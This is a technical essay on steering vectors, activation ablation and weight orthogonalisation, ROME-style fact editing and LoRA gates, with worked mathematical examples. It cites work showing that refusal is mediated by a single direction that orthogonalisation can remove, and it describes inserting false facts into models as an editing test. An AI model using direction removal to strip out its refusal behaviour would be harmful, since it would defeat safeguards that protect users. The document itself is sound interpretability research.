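During generation, a model normally caches the keys and values of earlier tokens instead of recomputing them. If steering starts after the prompt, the prompt's cached keys and values come from the unsteered model. If the vector is added to a bias instead, the prompt's keys and values in all later layers come from the shifted residual stream. To reproduce steering that starts after the prompt, an engineer could process the prompt with the original weights, keep the cache and switch to the edited weights for the remaining tokens. But this requires changing the weights during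 the run, so it is not equivalent to a permanent weight edit.

Raschka describes "attention sinks", tokens at the start of a text that always receive attention and can hold generally useful information about the whole sequence. A bias shifts these tokens too and can influence every later position through them, whereas steering that starts after them leaves them unchanged.

Sometimes no weight edit can restrict a shift to one position. One example is a model with standard attention that encodes position only by rotating its queries and keys, run on a text that repeats one token with no special start token. Every position begins with the same vector. Each attention head then averages identical values, and since its attention probabilities sum to one, it gets the same result at every position, whatever the attention pattern. The MLP also gives the same output everywhere, and the same reasoning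 applies to each later layer. The residual stream is therefore identical at all positions for any choice of weights, whereas adding a steering vector at only one position makes that position differ.

The activation-addition method in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* meets some of the conditions for a bias edit, but it doesn't add the same vector at every position. It pads two contrasting prompts to the same length and subtracts one prompt's activations at layer l from the other's, which gives one vector per token. It then scales these vectors by a coefficient and adds them to the user's prompt's activations at that layer, starting at the first position.

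The paper calls these vectors "virtual bias terms", which is a fair analogy for how they enter the computation but not an exact equivalence. They don't depend on the user's text, and they enter the residual stream, where a bias in layer l − 1 could add a constant. GPT-2-XL, one of the models in the experiments, has the necessary biases and no norm after the modules that write to the residual stream. But the recipe adds different vectors at different positions and nothing after the last token of the padded prompts, whereas a bias would add the same vector at every position.

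The recipe has an exact weight counterpart at GPT-2-XL's first layer. There, the difference between the two prompts at position i is the difference between the embeddings of their i-th tokens. The equivalent weight edit multiplies this difference by the coefficient and adds it to row i of the position table. In the paper's experiments, a vector for the topic of weddings already had an effect at the first layer but worked best at layer 6. Editing the position table is not exactly equivalent to adding the vector at layer 6, because the earlier layers would process the change first.

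The same paper describes *Inference-Time Intervention* as adding its vector at all positions. In that form, the method meets the position condition, and the bias that Li and colleagues store reproduces the intervention exactly.

### Replacing an output with a stored vector

Replacing a component's output with the same stored vector p at every position is exactly equivalent to setting the matrix W in the component's last step to zero and the bias to p. Researchers use such patches to test what a component contributes. They set p to zero in zero ablation and to the component's average output over some dataset in mean ablation. If the model has no biases, zero ablation only requires changing existing weights, but mean ablation requires adding a bias.

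The same method works for part of a component. An MLP unit with activation z and output column c adds zc to the residual stream. Replacing z with its mean z̄ is equivalent to adding z̄c to the down-projection's bias and setting the column to zero. Replacing a whole attention head's contribution with its average is equivalent to adding that average to the output projection's bias and setting the head's part of the projection to zero.

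Mean ablation is therefore zero ablation plus a constant shift. Suppose a unit has an activation of 4 on a quarter of the tokens and 0 on the rest, so its mean is 1. The original unit adds 4c on that quarter. Zero ablation removes this contribution, while mean ablation replaces it with c on every token. Mean ablation preserves the average contribution but removes the information about which tokens activated the unit.

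If an RMSNorm follows the writer, zero ablation still works because the norm maps zero to zero. Mean ablation of the norm's output needs another step, because averaging vectors that point in different directions gives a shorter vector, which the norm would scale back up to its standard size. One solution is to set the writer's matrix to zero, its bias to a vector of ones, and the norm's gains to the desired output p. Normalization leaves the ones unchanged, apart from the effect of the small constant that prevents division by zero, and multiplying by the gains then gives p.

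A patch at only one position generally has no equivalent weight edit. Setting W to zero removes the component's varying output at every position, because all positions share the same weights. The repeated-token example rules out other weight edits too, because on that text no weight edit can change the output at one position without changing it at the others.

### Training the same shift in two ways

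Training the same constant shift as a bias or as a steering vector can give different results. *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (Wu, Yu et al., 2025) compares a steering vector with BitFit, which fine-tunes biases but not weight matrices, and concludes that the two receive different gradients even at the same layer. The gradients do differ for some biases, but not for others.

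Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to the stream after the layer. For a steering vector w that enters the stream as αw, with a fixed strength α, the gradient is αg. For the bias, Wu and colleagues write

y = Wh + b, new stream = h + f(y)

where f is whatever the block does to y before adding it to the stream. Let J be the matrix of partial derivatives of f at y. A small change in b changes y by the same amount and the stream by J times that amount, so the gradient for b is Jᵀg. Their printed result is WᵀJᵀg, but the extra factor Wᵀ doesn't follow from their own derivatives. The bias enters after the multiplication by W, so W has no place in this gradient. It would appear in the gradient for h.

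Wu and colleagues give the biases of the attention and MLP output projections as examples of what BitFit can train. In a pre-norm model, both biases add directly to the residual stream, so f leaves y unchanged, J is the identity matrix, and the gradient for b is g. A steering vector added at the same point with α = 1 gets the same gradient. For the attention bias, that point is between attention and the MLP. A vector added after the whole block gets a different gradient from the attention bias because its effect doesn't pass through that block's MLP.

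The gradients do differ for a bias on the MLP's up-projection. In a plain MLP, f(y) = W_down φ(y), so the gradient for b is φ′(y) ⊙ (W_downᵀg). With ReLU, this is zero for every inactive unit. A small gradient step with learning rate η changes the stream by about −ηJJᵀg, whereas a step on a steering vector with α = 1 changes it by −ηg. But this bias also computes a different function from a steering vector, because its effect on the stream depends on which units are active and so isn't a constant shift. Query, key and value biases also affect the stream only through further computation.

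Wu and colleagues ran their experiments on Gemma 2 and Gemma 3, which have a norm after each writer, so f is that norm even for the down-projection's bias. Since norm(y) doesn't depend on y's length, the bias gets no gradient along y. On these models, the two gradients do differ for the biases that Wu and colleagues name, but because of the norm rather than W.

Even when a steering vector w, applied at strength α, computes the same function as a bias, α can change the speed of learning. One step of plain gradient descent changes w by −ηαg, where η is the learning rate and g is the gradient with respect to the shift αw, so the shift changes by −ηα²g. With α = 10, the shift moves 100 times as far as a bias would at the same learning rate. With Adam, a common optimiser that normalises the size of each parameter's gradient, it moves about 10 times as far. If α is fixed, adjusting the learning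 rate compensates for this. Wu and colleagues instead draw α at random during training so that one vector works at several strengths, which training a single bias doesn't require.

The choice of positions also affects training, because the gradient for a bias is a sum over all the tokens that the model processes, while a steering vector at selected positions gets gradients only from those positions. Weight decay, which pulls parameters towards zero during training, can create another difference. It pulls a steering vector v towards zero, which moves the model back towards the original. If the trained parameter is instead a bias that starts at b, weight decay pulls all of b + v towards zero, which can remove part of the original bias. Wu and colleagues set weight decay to zero.

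## Removing a direction from weights and from activations

A steering vector can push a model towards positive or negative sentiment, but it can't make the model ignore sentiment, because it adds the same shift to every activation. Suppose a model represents sentiment along a unit vector r, and the component r·h of the activation h is 3 on positive text and −3 on negative text. Bringing both components to zero requires subtracting 3r on positive text and adding 3r on negative text.

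Directional ablation can, because the amount it removes varies with the input:

h → h − r(r·h)

Weight orthogonalisation applies the same fixed rule to a writer:

W → W − r rᵀW and b → b − r(r·b)

Each column of W is a vector that the matrix can add to the residual stream, and the edit removes the column's component along r. The edit is rank-one, and its gate on an input m is r·Wm, the amount the original matrix would have written along r. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso et al., 2024) shows that orthogonalising every matrix that writes to the residual stream is equivalent to ablating r throughout the stream.

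Sentiment is a realistic example. In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) ablated sentiment directions at every layer and token while Pythia-2.8b classified film reviews it had previously classified correctly. Accuracy fell from 100% to 62%, while ablating random directions changed it by less than one point. In *Nine Emotion Centroids*, Radwan (2026) averaged a model's activations over about 50 short stories for each of nine emotion categories and ablated the direction along which the nine averages differed most. Accuracy on a sentiment test fell by 5.5 points in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, 15.8 in Qwen3-1.7B and 37.2 in Qwen3-8B, compared with at most 0.88 for random directions. Radwan's test took its answers from a separate classifier trained on the unmodified model's activations, so the drop shows how much that classifier relied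 on the direction. Tigges and colleagues used the model's own predictions, so their result is better evidence that the model itself relies on the sentiment directions.

### Why ablation and orthogonalisation are equivalent

Let P = I − rrᵀ. Ablation then maps h to Ph, and orthogonalisation replaces W with PW and b with Pb. The proof uses the facts that P distributes over sums, so P(x + y) = Px + Py, and that applying P twice is the same as applying it once, because the first application removes the entire component along r.

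We compare two copies of a pre-norm model. The ablated copy keeps its original weights, and we apply P to its residual stream at every position, after the embedding and after each attention component or MLP adds its output. The edited copy runs without any intervention, but we first multiply P into all the parameters that write to the residual stream: the embedding vectors, any position vectors, the attention output projections, the MLP down-projections and the biases of those projections.

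The ablated and edited copies start with the same residual stream. If a token has embedding e and position vector p, the ablated copy starts with P(e + p), which equals the edited copy's Pe + Pp because P is linear.

Now suppose that the two streams are still equal just before some attention component or MLP. Call the stream at one position s. It has no component along r, so Ps = s. Both copies have the same readers, so the component computes the same internal vector m in both. Its last step adds Wm + b to the stream in the ablated copy, which then applies P:

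P(s + Wm + b) = s + PWm + Pb

The edited copy adds PWm + Pb to s and gets the same result. The new stream is again orthogonal to r, so the same argument applies to every later component. The unembedding therefore receives the same vector in both copies and gives the same probabilities on every text.

The proof holds even though the norms are nonlinear, because each norm acts on s, which is the same in both copies. It also applies unchanged to a model that runs attention and the MLP in parallel, where both take the same s as input.

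The proof also covers removing several directions at once. For this case, *A Systematic Study of Training-Free Methods for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (2026) gives P = I − VVᵀ, where the columns of V are perpendicular unit vectors. P doesn't have to be symmetric. For example, the matrix in LEACE is generally an oblique projection, which removes one set of directions by moving activations along another, and it has both properties the proof uses.

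GPT-2 ties its weights, using the same matrix for the embedding and the unembedding, so orthogonalising the embedding also changes the unembedding. The logit for token t becomes (Pe_t)·x = e_t·(Px), where P removes the component along r and x is the normalised final stream. The stream has no component along r before the last norm, but the norm's gains can create one in x, which affects the logits under the original unembedding but not under the edited one. To make the weight edit exactly equivalent to the activation intervention, the engineer has to store an unedited copy of the matrix for the unembedding.

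### An example in two dimensions

Let the stream be two numbers wide, with r = (0.6, 0.8) as the sentiment direction. The model has one MLP unit and no norm. The unit reads the stream with the row w = (1, 0.5), applies ReLU, and writes along the column c = (0, 5). The column's component along r is 4, so orthogonalisation changes it to

c − 4r = (0, 5) − (2.4, 3.2) = (−2.4, 1.8)

The table follows two tokens through the ablated copy and the edited copy.

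| | "delightful" | "dreadful" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original embedding | (5, 0) | (0, −5) |
| Its component along r | 3 | −4 |
| Stream without that component, both copies | (3.2, −2.4) | (2.4, −1.8) |
| Unit's activation, both copies | 2 | 1.5 |
| Ablated copy: stream after the unit writes | (3.2, 7.6) | (2.4, 5.7) |
| Ablated copy: component along r | 8 | 6 |
| Ablated copy: stream after ablation | (−1.6, 1.2) | (−1.2, 0.9) |
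| Edited copy: what the unit writes | (−4.8, 3.6) | (−3.6, 2.7) |
| Edited copy: stream after the unit writes | (−1.6, 1.2) | (−1.2, 0.9) |

Ablation subtracts 3r and then 8r for "delightful", and −4r and then 6r for "dreadful". No constant vector could replace either step for both tokens, but a permanent change to the weights reproduces all four subtractions because ablation is linear in the activation and so meets the general criterion for folding into a matrix.

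### What the ablation has to cover

Many published ablations act at fewer places than the proof assumes, and then orthogonalised writers don't reproduce them.

Ablation at one layer is the extreme case. *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* (2026) removes a set of emotion directions at a single selected layer of each Qwen model it tests. If the ablation acts after that layer's MLP, it changes the stream from h′ + Wm + b to Ph′ + PWm + Pb. Orthogonalising the down-projection W and its bias b produces PWm and Pb, but not Ph′, because h′ arrives through the skip connection, which has no weight matrix to edit.

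The MLP also can't cancel the component of h′ along r by writing −r(r·h′), because it receives only norm(h′). Doubling h′ doubles the amount to cancel but leaves norm(h′) unchanged. Orthogonalising all the earlier weights that write to the residual stream would keep r out of h′, but it would also prevent the earlier layers from using sentiment, whereas the single-layer ablation doesn't affect those layers.

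Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024), in *Refusal in LLMs Is an Affine Function*, intervene on the whole residual stream at one layer so that no information can bypass the intervention through the skip connection. This works at that layer, but later layers can still write along r.

Ablating each layer's residual stream once, as Radwan's rule does, comes closer to matching the edited copy but can still differ from it. If the ablation acts only at the end of the layer, the MLP can use whatever attention in the same layer wrote along r. In the edited copy, attention writes nothing along r, so the MLP receives a different input. Exact equality requires a second ablation between attention and the MLP.

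The direction also has to be the same everywhere. *From Behavior to Mechanism* meets this condition by using its direction from layer 40 throughout. Tigges and colleagues instead fit a separate sentiment direction in each layer. If an ablation removes r₁ after one layer and a different direction r₂ after the next, the stream that leaves the first layer can still have a component along r₂. Removing that component at the second layer changes what the skip connection carries, which is the same problem as with a single layer. Every writer could be orthogonalised against all the directions, but this would remove more than the ablation does.

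Finally, to match the weight edit, the ablation has to act at every token position, because the edited writers do. Tigges and colleagues found that accuracy fell by 38 points when they ablated the sentiment direction at all tokens, and by 18 when they ablated it only at commas, where the model seems to collect the sentiment of the preceding phrase. A permanent edit to the writers couldn't act only at commas.

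### What the weight edit has to cover

If an engineer misses one writer, it can still add a component along r. In the two-dimensional model, if the engineer edits the unit's column but not the embedding, "delightful" still starts with a sentiment component of 3. The edited column writes nothing along r, so the component is still 3 at the end. The unit also reads the unedited embedding, so its activation is 5 instead of 2. An unedited bias would add the same amount along r at every position.

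Published edits often deliberately skip some of the components that write to the residual stream. In *Debiasing Algorithm through Model Adaptation*, Limisiewicz, Mareček and Musil (2023) reduce gender bias in LLaMA 7B by projecting 256 directions out of the MLP down-projections in layers 21 to 29 of 32. They draw the projection as a separate module after the MLP but multiply it into the weight matrix, so the model has no extra parts. This is exactly equivalent to ablating those directions from the MLPs' outputs before the model adds them to the stream. It isn't equivalent to ablating the directions from the stream itself, because the embedding, the attention components and the other MLPs can still write gender information there.

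The edit nevertheless had a large effect. The paper's coefficient for how strongly a profession's stereotype influences the model's choice between "he" and "she" fell from 0.235 to −0.005. The coefficient for factual gender, as in "king", also fell, from 0.320 to 0.038, which is a drawback for most uses. On a test of identifying which person a pronoun refers to, the model was 40.3 percentage points more accurate on stereotypical than on anti-stereotypical sentences before the edit, and still 31.5 points more accurate after it. Perplexity, a measure of prediction error on ordinary text, rose from 26.1 to 28.9.

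Uppaal, He and colleagues (2024), in *Model Editing as a Robust and Denoised variant of DPO*, make a similar edit to reduce toxic language. In GPT-2 medium, they project two directions per layer out of the MLP down-projections from layer 11 upwards and leave attention untouched. This lowered the average toxicity score of the model's continuations from 48.00 to 26.83. They edit only the upper layers because this preserved the model's abilities better. Editing every component that writes to the residual stream may therefore not be desirable when the goal is to reduce a behaviour with little loss of ability, even though exact equivalence to ablating the directions from the stream requires it.

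Mixture-of-experts models have more writers to cover. In these models, a layer has many MLPs, called experts, and a router (a small reader matrix) selects a few of them for each token and adds up their outputs in computed proportions. If gₖ is the proportion for expert k, Wₖ its down-projection and mₖ its internal vector, then

P Σₖ gₖWₖmₖ = Σₖ gₖ(PWₖ)mₖ

The proof therefore still works as long as the engineer orthogonalises every expert, including any shared expert that processes all tokens. A missed expert can be hard to notice. If the router selects it for one token in a thousand, r returns only at those positions, and a short test may include none of them.

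A norm between a component's output and the residual stream, as in Gemma, breaks the equivalence even when the engineer edits every matrix that writes to the stream. Suppose a component outputs y = (7, 1). Its projection onto r = (0.6, 0.8) has length 5, and removing it leaves (4, −3). An RMSNorm with gains of 1 turns y into (1.4, 0.2), and ablating r afterwards gives (0.8, −0.6). If the engineer instead orthogonalises the component's output weights against r, the norm turns (4, −3) into about (1.13, −0.85). Both methods remove r, but the remaining vector is about 41% larger in the edited model.

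The norm can also reintroduce a component along r if its gains differ between coordinates. With gains of 1 and 2, it turns (4, −3) into about (1.13, −1.70), which has a component of −0.68 along r.

An engineer can prevent r from returning to the stream by orthogonalising the writer against g ⊙ r, where g is the vector of gains. This works because r·(g ⊙ y) = (g ⊙ r)·y, so an output with no component along g ⊙ r has none along r after the norm. The edit still changes the size of what remains, and usually its direction, so the result differs from ablation. Matching ablation exactly would require a new matrix P after the norm, because the gains can only rescale each coordinate separately.

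### Editing the readers instead

An engineer can also edit the readers and leave the writers unchanged. For a norm with gains of 1, the edit is W → WP. An edited reader's output does not depend on the component along r of the normalised vector it receives.

However, the norm computes its scale from the whole stream, including the part along r, so a strong sentiment component still shrinks everything else that an edited reader receives. With h = (7, 1), as before, ablating r before the norm gives the reader (1.13, −0.85). Editing the reader instead makes it output what the original reader would for (0.8, −0.6). If the component along r is 15 instead of 5 and the remainder is the same, the stream is (13, 9), and the edited reader outputs what the original would for (0.36, −0.27).

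In a wide model, this effect can be small. If r accounts for 1% of the stream's squared length, it shrinks the other components by about 0.5%. If the gains g differ between coordinates, they turn a component along r into one along g ⊙ r, so the edited reader has to send g ⊙ r to zero instead of r.

Reader edits have an advantage over writer edits when the directions differ between layers, because each reader can be edited to remove its own set. *LEACE* (2023) describes an experiment of this form, called concept scrubbing, that removes linear information about parts of speech from the input to every transformer block. It fits a separate map for each layer, in order, because each removal changes the activations that reach the next layer. Scrubbing raised LLaMA 7B's prediction loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while removing random directions left it at 0.69.

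The maps are affine and act just after the norm, so one could fold each map into the weights and biases of the linear layers that read its output. This reproduces the intervention exactly, but the residual stream still contains the part-of-speech information and the norm's scale still depends on it.

### Removing only part of the component

Someone who wants to weaken sentiment without removing it might choose a strength λ and use

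h → h − λr(r·h) or W → W − λr rᵀW

With λ = 0.5, the activation rule halves the component along the direction that is already in the residual stream, while the weight edit halves the component that each module adds to the stream. The two give different results if the rule is applied at every site.

Suppose three successive writers add 4, 2 and 2 along r, and that these amounts don't depend on the stream. The edited writers add 2, 1 and 1, for a total of 4. The repeated rule halves the component after each write. It first halves 4 to 2. The second and third writers each bring the component back to 4, and the rule halves it to 2 each time, so the final component is 2.

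The rule is applied after each write, so it scales earlier contributions more times than later ones. It halves the first writer's contribution three times, the second's twice and the third's once, which leaves 4/8 + 2/4 + 2/2 = 2. If n writers add w₁, …, wₙ along r, the edited weights leave (1 − λ)(w₁ + … + wₙ), while the repeated rule multiplies each wₖ by (1 − λ)ⁿ⁻ᵏ⁺¹. The two agree for all possible writes only if repeating the rule has no further effect, which requires λ = 0 or λ = 1.

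The difference is large in a deep model. A model with 32 layers has 65 sites, one after the embedding and two in each layer. With λ = 0.1, the repeated rule multiplies the embedding's component by 0.9⁶⁵, or about 0.001, by the last site. It therefore removes about 99.9% of the component, while the weight edit with the same λ removes 10%.

Giving each writer its own strength doesn't solve this, because the first contribution has to be reduced to half at the first site and a quarter at the next, but a writer adds it to the stream only once. Applying the partial rule to each component's output before the model adds it to the stream reproduces the weight edit at run time. *Projective Methods for Mitigating Gender Bias in Pre-trained Language Models* (2024) uses partial removal in BERT, removing each gender direction in proportion to the variance it explains. The effect of such a method depends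 on the number and location of the sites as well as the strength.

Reflection, which reverses the component along the direction, is the case λ = 2, and here too the edited weights and the repeated activation rule give different results. With writes of 4, 2 and 2, the edited weights give −4 − 2 − 2 = −8. The repeated rule flips the first write to −4. Adding 2 gives −2, which flips to 2, and adding the last 2 gives 4, which flips to −4. Gaintseva and colleagues write that both projection and reflection can go directly into the weights when they act on specific layers, for example on the output of self-attention. This is right for the output of a single part of the model, where any linear map can be folded into the weights. When the operation is repeated at every site on the whole residual stream, only the full projection can be folded in.

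### Setting the component to a chosen value

Zero is not always a neutral value. Marshall and colleagues argue that typical activations are often far from the origin, so removing a component entirely may move an activation somewhere unusual. They measure the component from a reference point v₀ instead, such as the average activation on text without the behaviour in question. With a unit vector r, the rule is

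h → h − r(r·h) + c r

where c is r·v₀ plus any further amount that the user chooses. Every activation then has the component c along r. If v₀ is the average activation over a dataset, the rule keeps the average and removes only the variation around it.

Results from Uppaal and colleagues suggest why the average can matter. Before choosing toxic directions, they remove the part that lies along the mean activation on non-toxic text, which seems to be associated with punctuation and other frequent tokens. Without this step, the projection reduced the toxicity score further, to 9.91, but perplexity was 94.89 instead of 32.50, and the model produced nonsense. They solved this by choosing different directions, but setting the component to its average might also work, since later layers would still receive it at its usual level.

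For the output of one component, the affine rule becomes a projection plus a bias:

W → PW and b → Pb + c r

To hold the component along r at c throughout the residual stream, the engineer orthogonalises every writer against r, then adds c r once, to every row of the embedding matrix. No later writer changes the component, so it stays at c. If the engineer also added c r to every other writer's bias, the additions would accumulate, and with 65 writers the component would end at 65c.

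The induction proof carries over. Let the stream before a component be q + c r, where q has no part along r. The rule turns the updated stream into

P(q + c r + Wm + b) + c r = q + PWm + Pb + c r

The edited copy starts from q + c r and adds PWm + Pb, which gives the same vector. In the two-dimensional model with c = 1, "delightful" starts at (3.8, −1.6) instead of (3.2, −2.4). The unit's activation is 3 instead of 2, and both copies end at (−3.4, 3.8), whose component along r is 1. The choice of c therefore affects more than the component along r, because the unit's activation depends on that component and changes what the unit writes in other directions.

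To change the target value from c to c′ after some layer, the engineer adds (c′ − c)r to the bias of that layer's down-projection. The affine rule is therefore more flexible than plain ablation, because the target can vary between layers, although the direction must stay the same.

A constant target still erases every difference between inputs along r. *Mitigating Gender Stereotypes in Hindi and Marathi* (2022) sets the gender component of word vectors to a constant instead of zero, partly because plain projection also alters words such as "king" and "queen", whose gender is part of their meaning. But if both words receive the same constant, the gender direction no longer distinguishes them. *Dual Debiasing* (Limisiewicz, Mareček and Musil, 2025) addresses this by changing the projection. It multiplies the MLP weights by a modified LEACE matrix that leaves directions carrying mostly factual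 gender in place. In Llama 2 13B, this edit reduced the influence of factual gender from 0.322 to 0.206, while the version without this exception reduced it to 0.159. The influence of stereotypes fell from 0.244 to 0.119 with the exception and to 0.098 without it.

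## Weight edits whose effect depends on the input

Weight orthogonalisation measures and removes the output's component along a single direction r. A general rank-one edit ΔW = u aᵀ uses separate directions for reading and writing. On an input x, the layer's output becomes

Wx + u(aᵀx) = Wx + (a·x) u

The gate a·x sets the size and sign of the change, and u sets its direction.

No constant shift at the layer's output can match this edit on two inputs with different gates. As before, a constant can fit both x₁ and x₂ only if ΔW(x₁ − x₂) = 0, which for a rank-one edit means

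(a·x₁ − a·x₂) u = 0

Since the gates a·x₁ and a·x₂ differ, a constant shift can match the edit on both inputs only if u is zero, in which case the edit does nothing. If u is nonzero, the edit's shifts on the two inputs are |a·x₁ − a·x₂| ‖u‖ apart, so any constant shift has an error of at least half that distance on at least one input.

For example, let a be a direction for French text, with a·x = 4 at the end of a French prompt and 0 at the end of an English one. An engineer edits the unembedding, choosing u to raise the logit of the token "oui" by 1 and leave the other logits unchanged.

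| | French prompt | English prompt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gate | 4 | 0 |
| Change to the logit of "oui" from the weight edit | +4 | 0 |
| Change from the best constant for the pair | +2 | +2 |
| Error of the constant | −2 | +2 |

The constant's error of 2 in the logit makes the odds of "oui" too low by a factor of e² (about 7.4) after the French prompt and too high by the same factor after the English one. If only one prompt in a hundred is French, the best constant is +0.04, which is 1% of the edit's effect on French prompts.

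A rule that depends on the layer's original output could approximate the edit more closely, but it matches the edit exactly only if that output determines a·x, which is the null-space criterion again.

### Fact editing with a rank-one edit

Fact editing depends on this selectivity. To make a model answer that the Eiffel Tower is in New York, an edit must have a large effect on prompts about the tower and none on prompts about the Louvre. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), which makes one rank-one edit to one MLP down-projection. ROME is now of historical interest because it changes only one fact at a time, but later methods such as MEMIT, which edits many facts at once, build on its formula.

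The down-projection W takes in the activations of the MLP's units, a vector that Meng and colleagues call the key, k. ROME first computes kₛ, the average key at the last token of the subject's name, over texts that put different random words before the name. It then finds v, an output of W at that token that leads the model to the new answer. Gradient descent on v raises the probability of the new answer, with a penalty for changing what the model predicts after "Eiffel Tower is a". The edit is

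ΔW = (v − Wkₛ)(C⁻¹kₛ)ᵀ / (kₛᵀC⁻¹kₛ)

where C is the average of kkᵀ over a sample of Wikipedia text, a covariance matrix without the mean subtracted. The vector u is v − Wkₛ, the difference between the desired output and the current one, and the gate is

g(k) = kₛᵀC⁻¹k / (kₛᵀC⁻¹kₛ)

On the subject's key, the gate is 1 and the output is exactly v.

Other gates also equal 1 on kₛ. The simplest is kₛ·k/‖kₛ‖², but keys tend to share large common components, which make this gate large on nearly every input. Suppose ordinary keys are (10, 1) and (10, −1), equally often, and the subject's key is (10, 7). The simple gate is 0.72 and 0.62 on the two ordinary keys, so the edit would affect almost every input. Here C is diagonal with entries 100 and 1, so C⁻¹ divides the first entry of a key by 100 and leaves the second unchanged. ROME's gate, which uses C⁻¹, is 0.16 and −0.12 on the same keys.

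Of all linear gates that equal 1 on the subject's key kₛ, ROME's has the lowest mean square on ordinary text. The mean square of a gate a·k is aᵀCa, and minimising it under the condition a·kₛ = 1 gives ROME's gate, a = C⁻¹kₛ/(kₛᵀC⁻¹kₛ). The minimum is 1/(kₛᵀC⁻¹kₛ), or 0.02 in the example. It gets smaller as the subject's key gets more unusual, but it never reaches zero.

Oskin tested the role of the inverse covariance by replacing C⁻¹ with the identity matrix in a model with GPT-2 small's architecture. The edit still brought the target token to rank five in the intended contexts, but in all other contexts it promoted the token seventy times as far as the edit with C⁻¹ did.

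### How selective fact edits are

In the first tests, Meng and colleagues inserted 7,500 false facts into GPT-2 XL, one at a time. The new answer became more probable than the old one on essentially all the edited prompts and on 96.4% of paraphrases. On prompts about related subjects for which the old answer is true, that answer was more probable than the inserted one 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% in the unedited model and 40.4% after ordinary fine-tuning of one layer. After an edit changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine, the model still gave astronomy as the field of the physicist Robert Millikan, as it had before the edit.

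Hu, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge in Superposition*, computed the gate g for all pairs among 128 subjects, at every layer of eleven models from the GPT-2, GPT-J, Pythia and Llama families. The values clustered around zero, more tightly in larger models, but every model had a few pairs with large values. At the first layer, the gate between "Vladimir Mayakovsky" and "Vladimir Bukovsky" was above 0.95 in four models and 1.00 in GPT-J, so an edit at that layer that changed one man's native language to French would also change the other's.

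A shared last token seems a more likely explanation for such pairs than the one Hu and colleagues give, which is that the knowledge is related because both men are native Russian speakers. GPT-J runs attention and the MLP in parallel, so its first MLP receives only the current token's embedding, and any two names that end in the same token give it exactly the same key. This would also explain another pair with a gate of 1.00 in GPT-J's first layer, "Windows 8.1" and "Mac OS X 10.1". Editing a middle layer, as ROME normally does, avoids these exact collisions because attention has by then added information from the rest of the name.

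After many edits, an unrelated input receives a small multiple of every edit's u. Hu and colleagues argue that these leaks add up linearly and eventually ruin the model. But they also find that the gates average about zero, so if the leaks are independent, they partly cancel and their total grows only with the square root of the number of edits. For example, a hundred leaks of typical size 0.05 along one direction would add up to about 0.5 instead of 5.

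A more serious failure occurs when the edited subject appears in the prompt. *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models* (2023) introduced a test that states the edited fact before asking about another subject. *Revealing and Mitigating Over-Attention in Knowledge Editing* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) applied a similar test to GPT-J and added questions about other attributes of the edited subject. Each score is the share of prompts on which the true answer is more probable than the inserted one.

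| Prompt after moving the Eiffel Tower to New York | Unedited | ROME | MEMIT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Where is the Louvre? | 82.4% | 79.5% | 82.5% |
| Where is the Louvre? (after stating the edited fact) | 62.0% | 30.4% | 30.6% |
| What colour is the Eiffel Tower? | 79.7% | 11.9% | 17.4% |

The last row follows largely from the gate's design. In "The Eiffel Tower is painted", the question comes after the name, and a token can attend only to earlier tokens, so the gate at the end of the name is the same whatever the question is. When the question comes first, the gate could in principle respond to it, but ROME averages kₛ over random beginnings so that the edit works in any context. The edit thus adds u on every mention of the tower, and later layers have to limit its effect to questions about location.

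Wang and colleagues traced the failure to those later layers, where some attention heads attend too much to the edited name. Restoring the unedited model's attention patterns in ten consecutive layers raised the average probability of the true answer more than eightfold on one of the two tests that mention the edited subject, and by 29% on the other. *One Mask to Rule Them All* (2026) also points to attention. A single sparse mask, trained on a small set of ROME and MEMIT edits, undid more than 80% of those edits and 70% of edits it had not been trained on. Since each edit has its own a and u, the mask must act on something the edits share.

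Specificity scores can be unreliable. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, found that only about a third of the reference answers in one standard test agreed with Llama-3-8B-Instruct's answers before any edit. The usual scores also correlated only weakly with how strongly the editing method protected other knowledge. Liu and colleagues instead compare the model's output probabilities before and after the edit, which is closer to equality on a dataset.

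### LoRA as a sum of gates

A LoRA update of rank n is a sum of n rank-one edits. If a₁, …, aₙ are the rows of A and b₁, …, bₙ the columns of B, then

BAx = (a₁·x) b₁ + … + (aₙ·x) bₙ

Each row of A is a gate, and the matching column of B is the direction it controls. *SOS-LoRA* (2026) notes that two inputs with the same n gate values receive the same change, even if they differ otherwise. Some variants have no single fixed ΔW to merge into the weights. For example, *Adaptive Utilization of Low-Rank Adaptation via Conditioned Gating* (2026) rescales the entries of A by amounts computed from the input.

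When n is larger than 1, the individual gates are not unique. For any invertible n × n matrix M, the matrices BM⁻¹ and MA have the same product as B and A but generally have different columns and rows. If B and A have full rank, the edit determines only the span of the gates and the span of the directions. A rank-one adapter has one gate and one direction, which are unique apart from their scale and sign.

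Ward, Riechers and Shai (2025), in *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals*, used rank-one adapters to study what a model learns when it is trained to reason. They trained an adapter on every attention and MLP matrix of Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct, using 1,000 worked solutions from a reasoning model. The adapters recovered 73% to 90% of the improvement from full fine-tuning on three benchmarks. The adapters have 448 gates in total, and a language model classified 22% of these as responding to one clear type of content, about the same rate as for ordinary MLP units. One gate responded to the word "Wait", and another responded to single-letter variables in mathematics.

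Ward and colleagues also tried to steer the model along the learned directions, with inconclusive results. They saw visible effects only at more than 50 times the normal activation size, where the model often backtracked. This may be because training paired each direction with a selective gate, so adding the direction everywhere is of little use, but the experiment doesn't establish this.

### Gates for faithful and unfaithful tokens

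*Token-Level Off-Policy Learning for Faithful Generation Under Distribution Shift* (Huang, Carvalho and colleagues, 2026) interprets A as a set of conditions and B as a set of steering vectors. Its training method, TOPL, uses summaries in which some tokens contradict the source document. It trains a small classifier on top of an intermediate layer, together with rank-4 LoRA adapters in the layers below, to predict whether each token is faithful. It then discards the classifier and merges the adapters into the weights, and the model writes summaries as usual. On 11 datasets not used in training, Qwen3-8B's average factuality score was 0.871 with TOPL and 0.853 with ordinary fine-tuning on good summaries.

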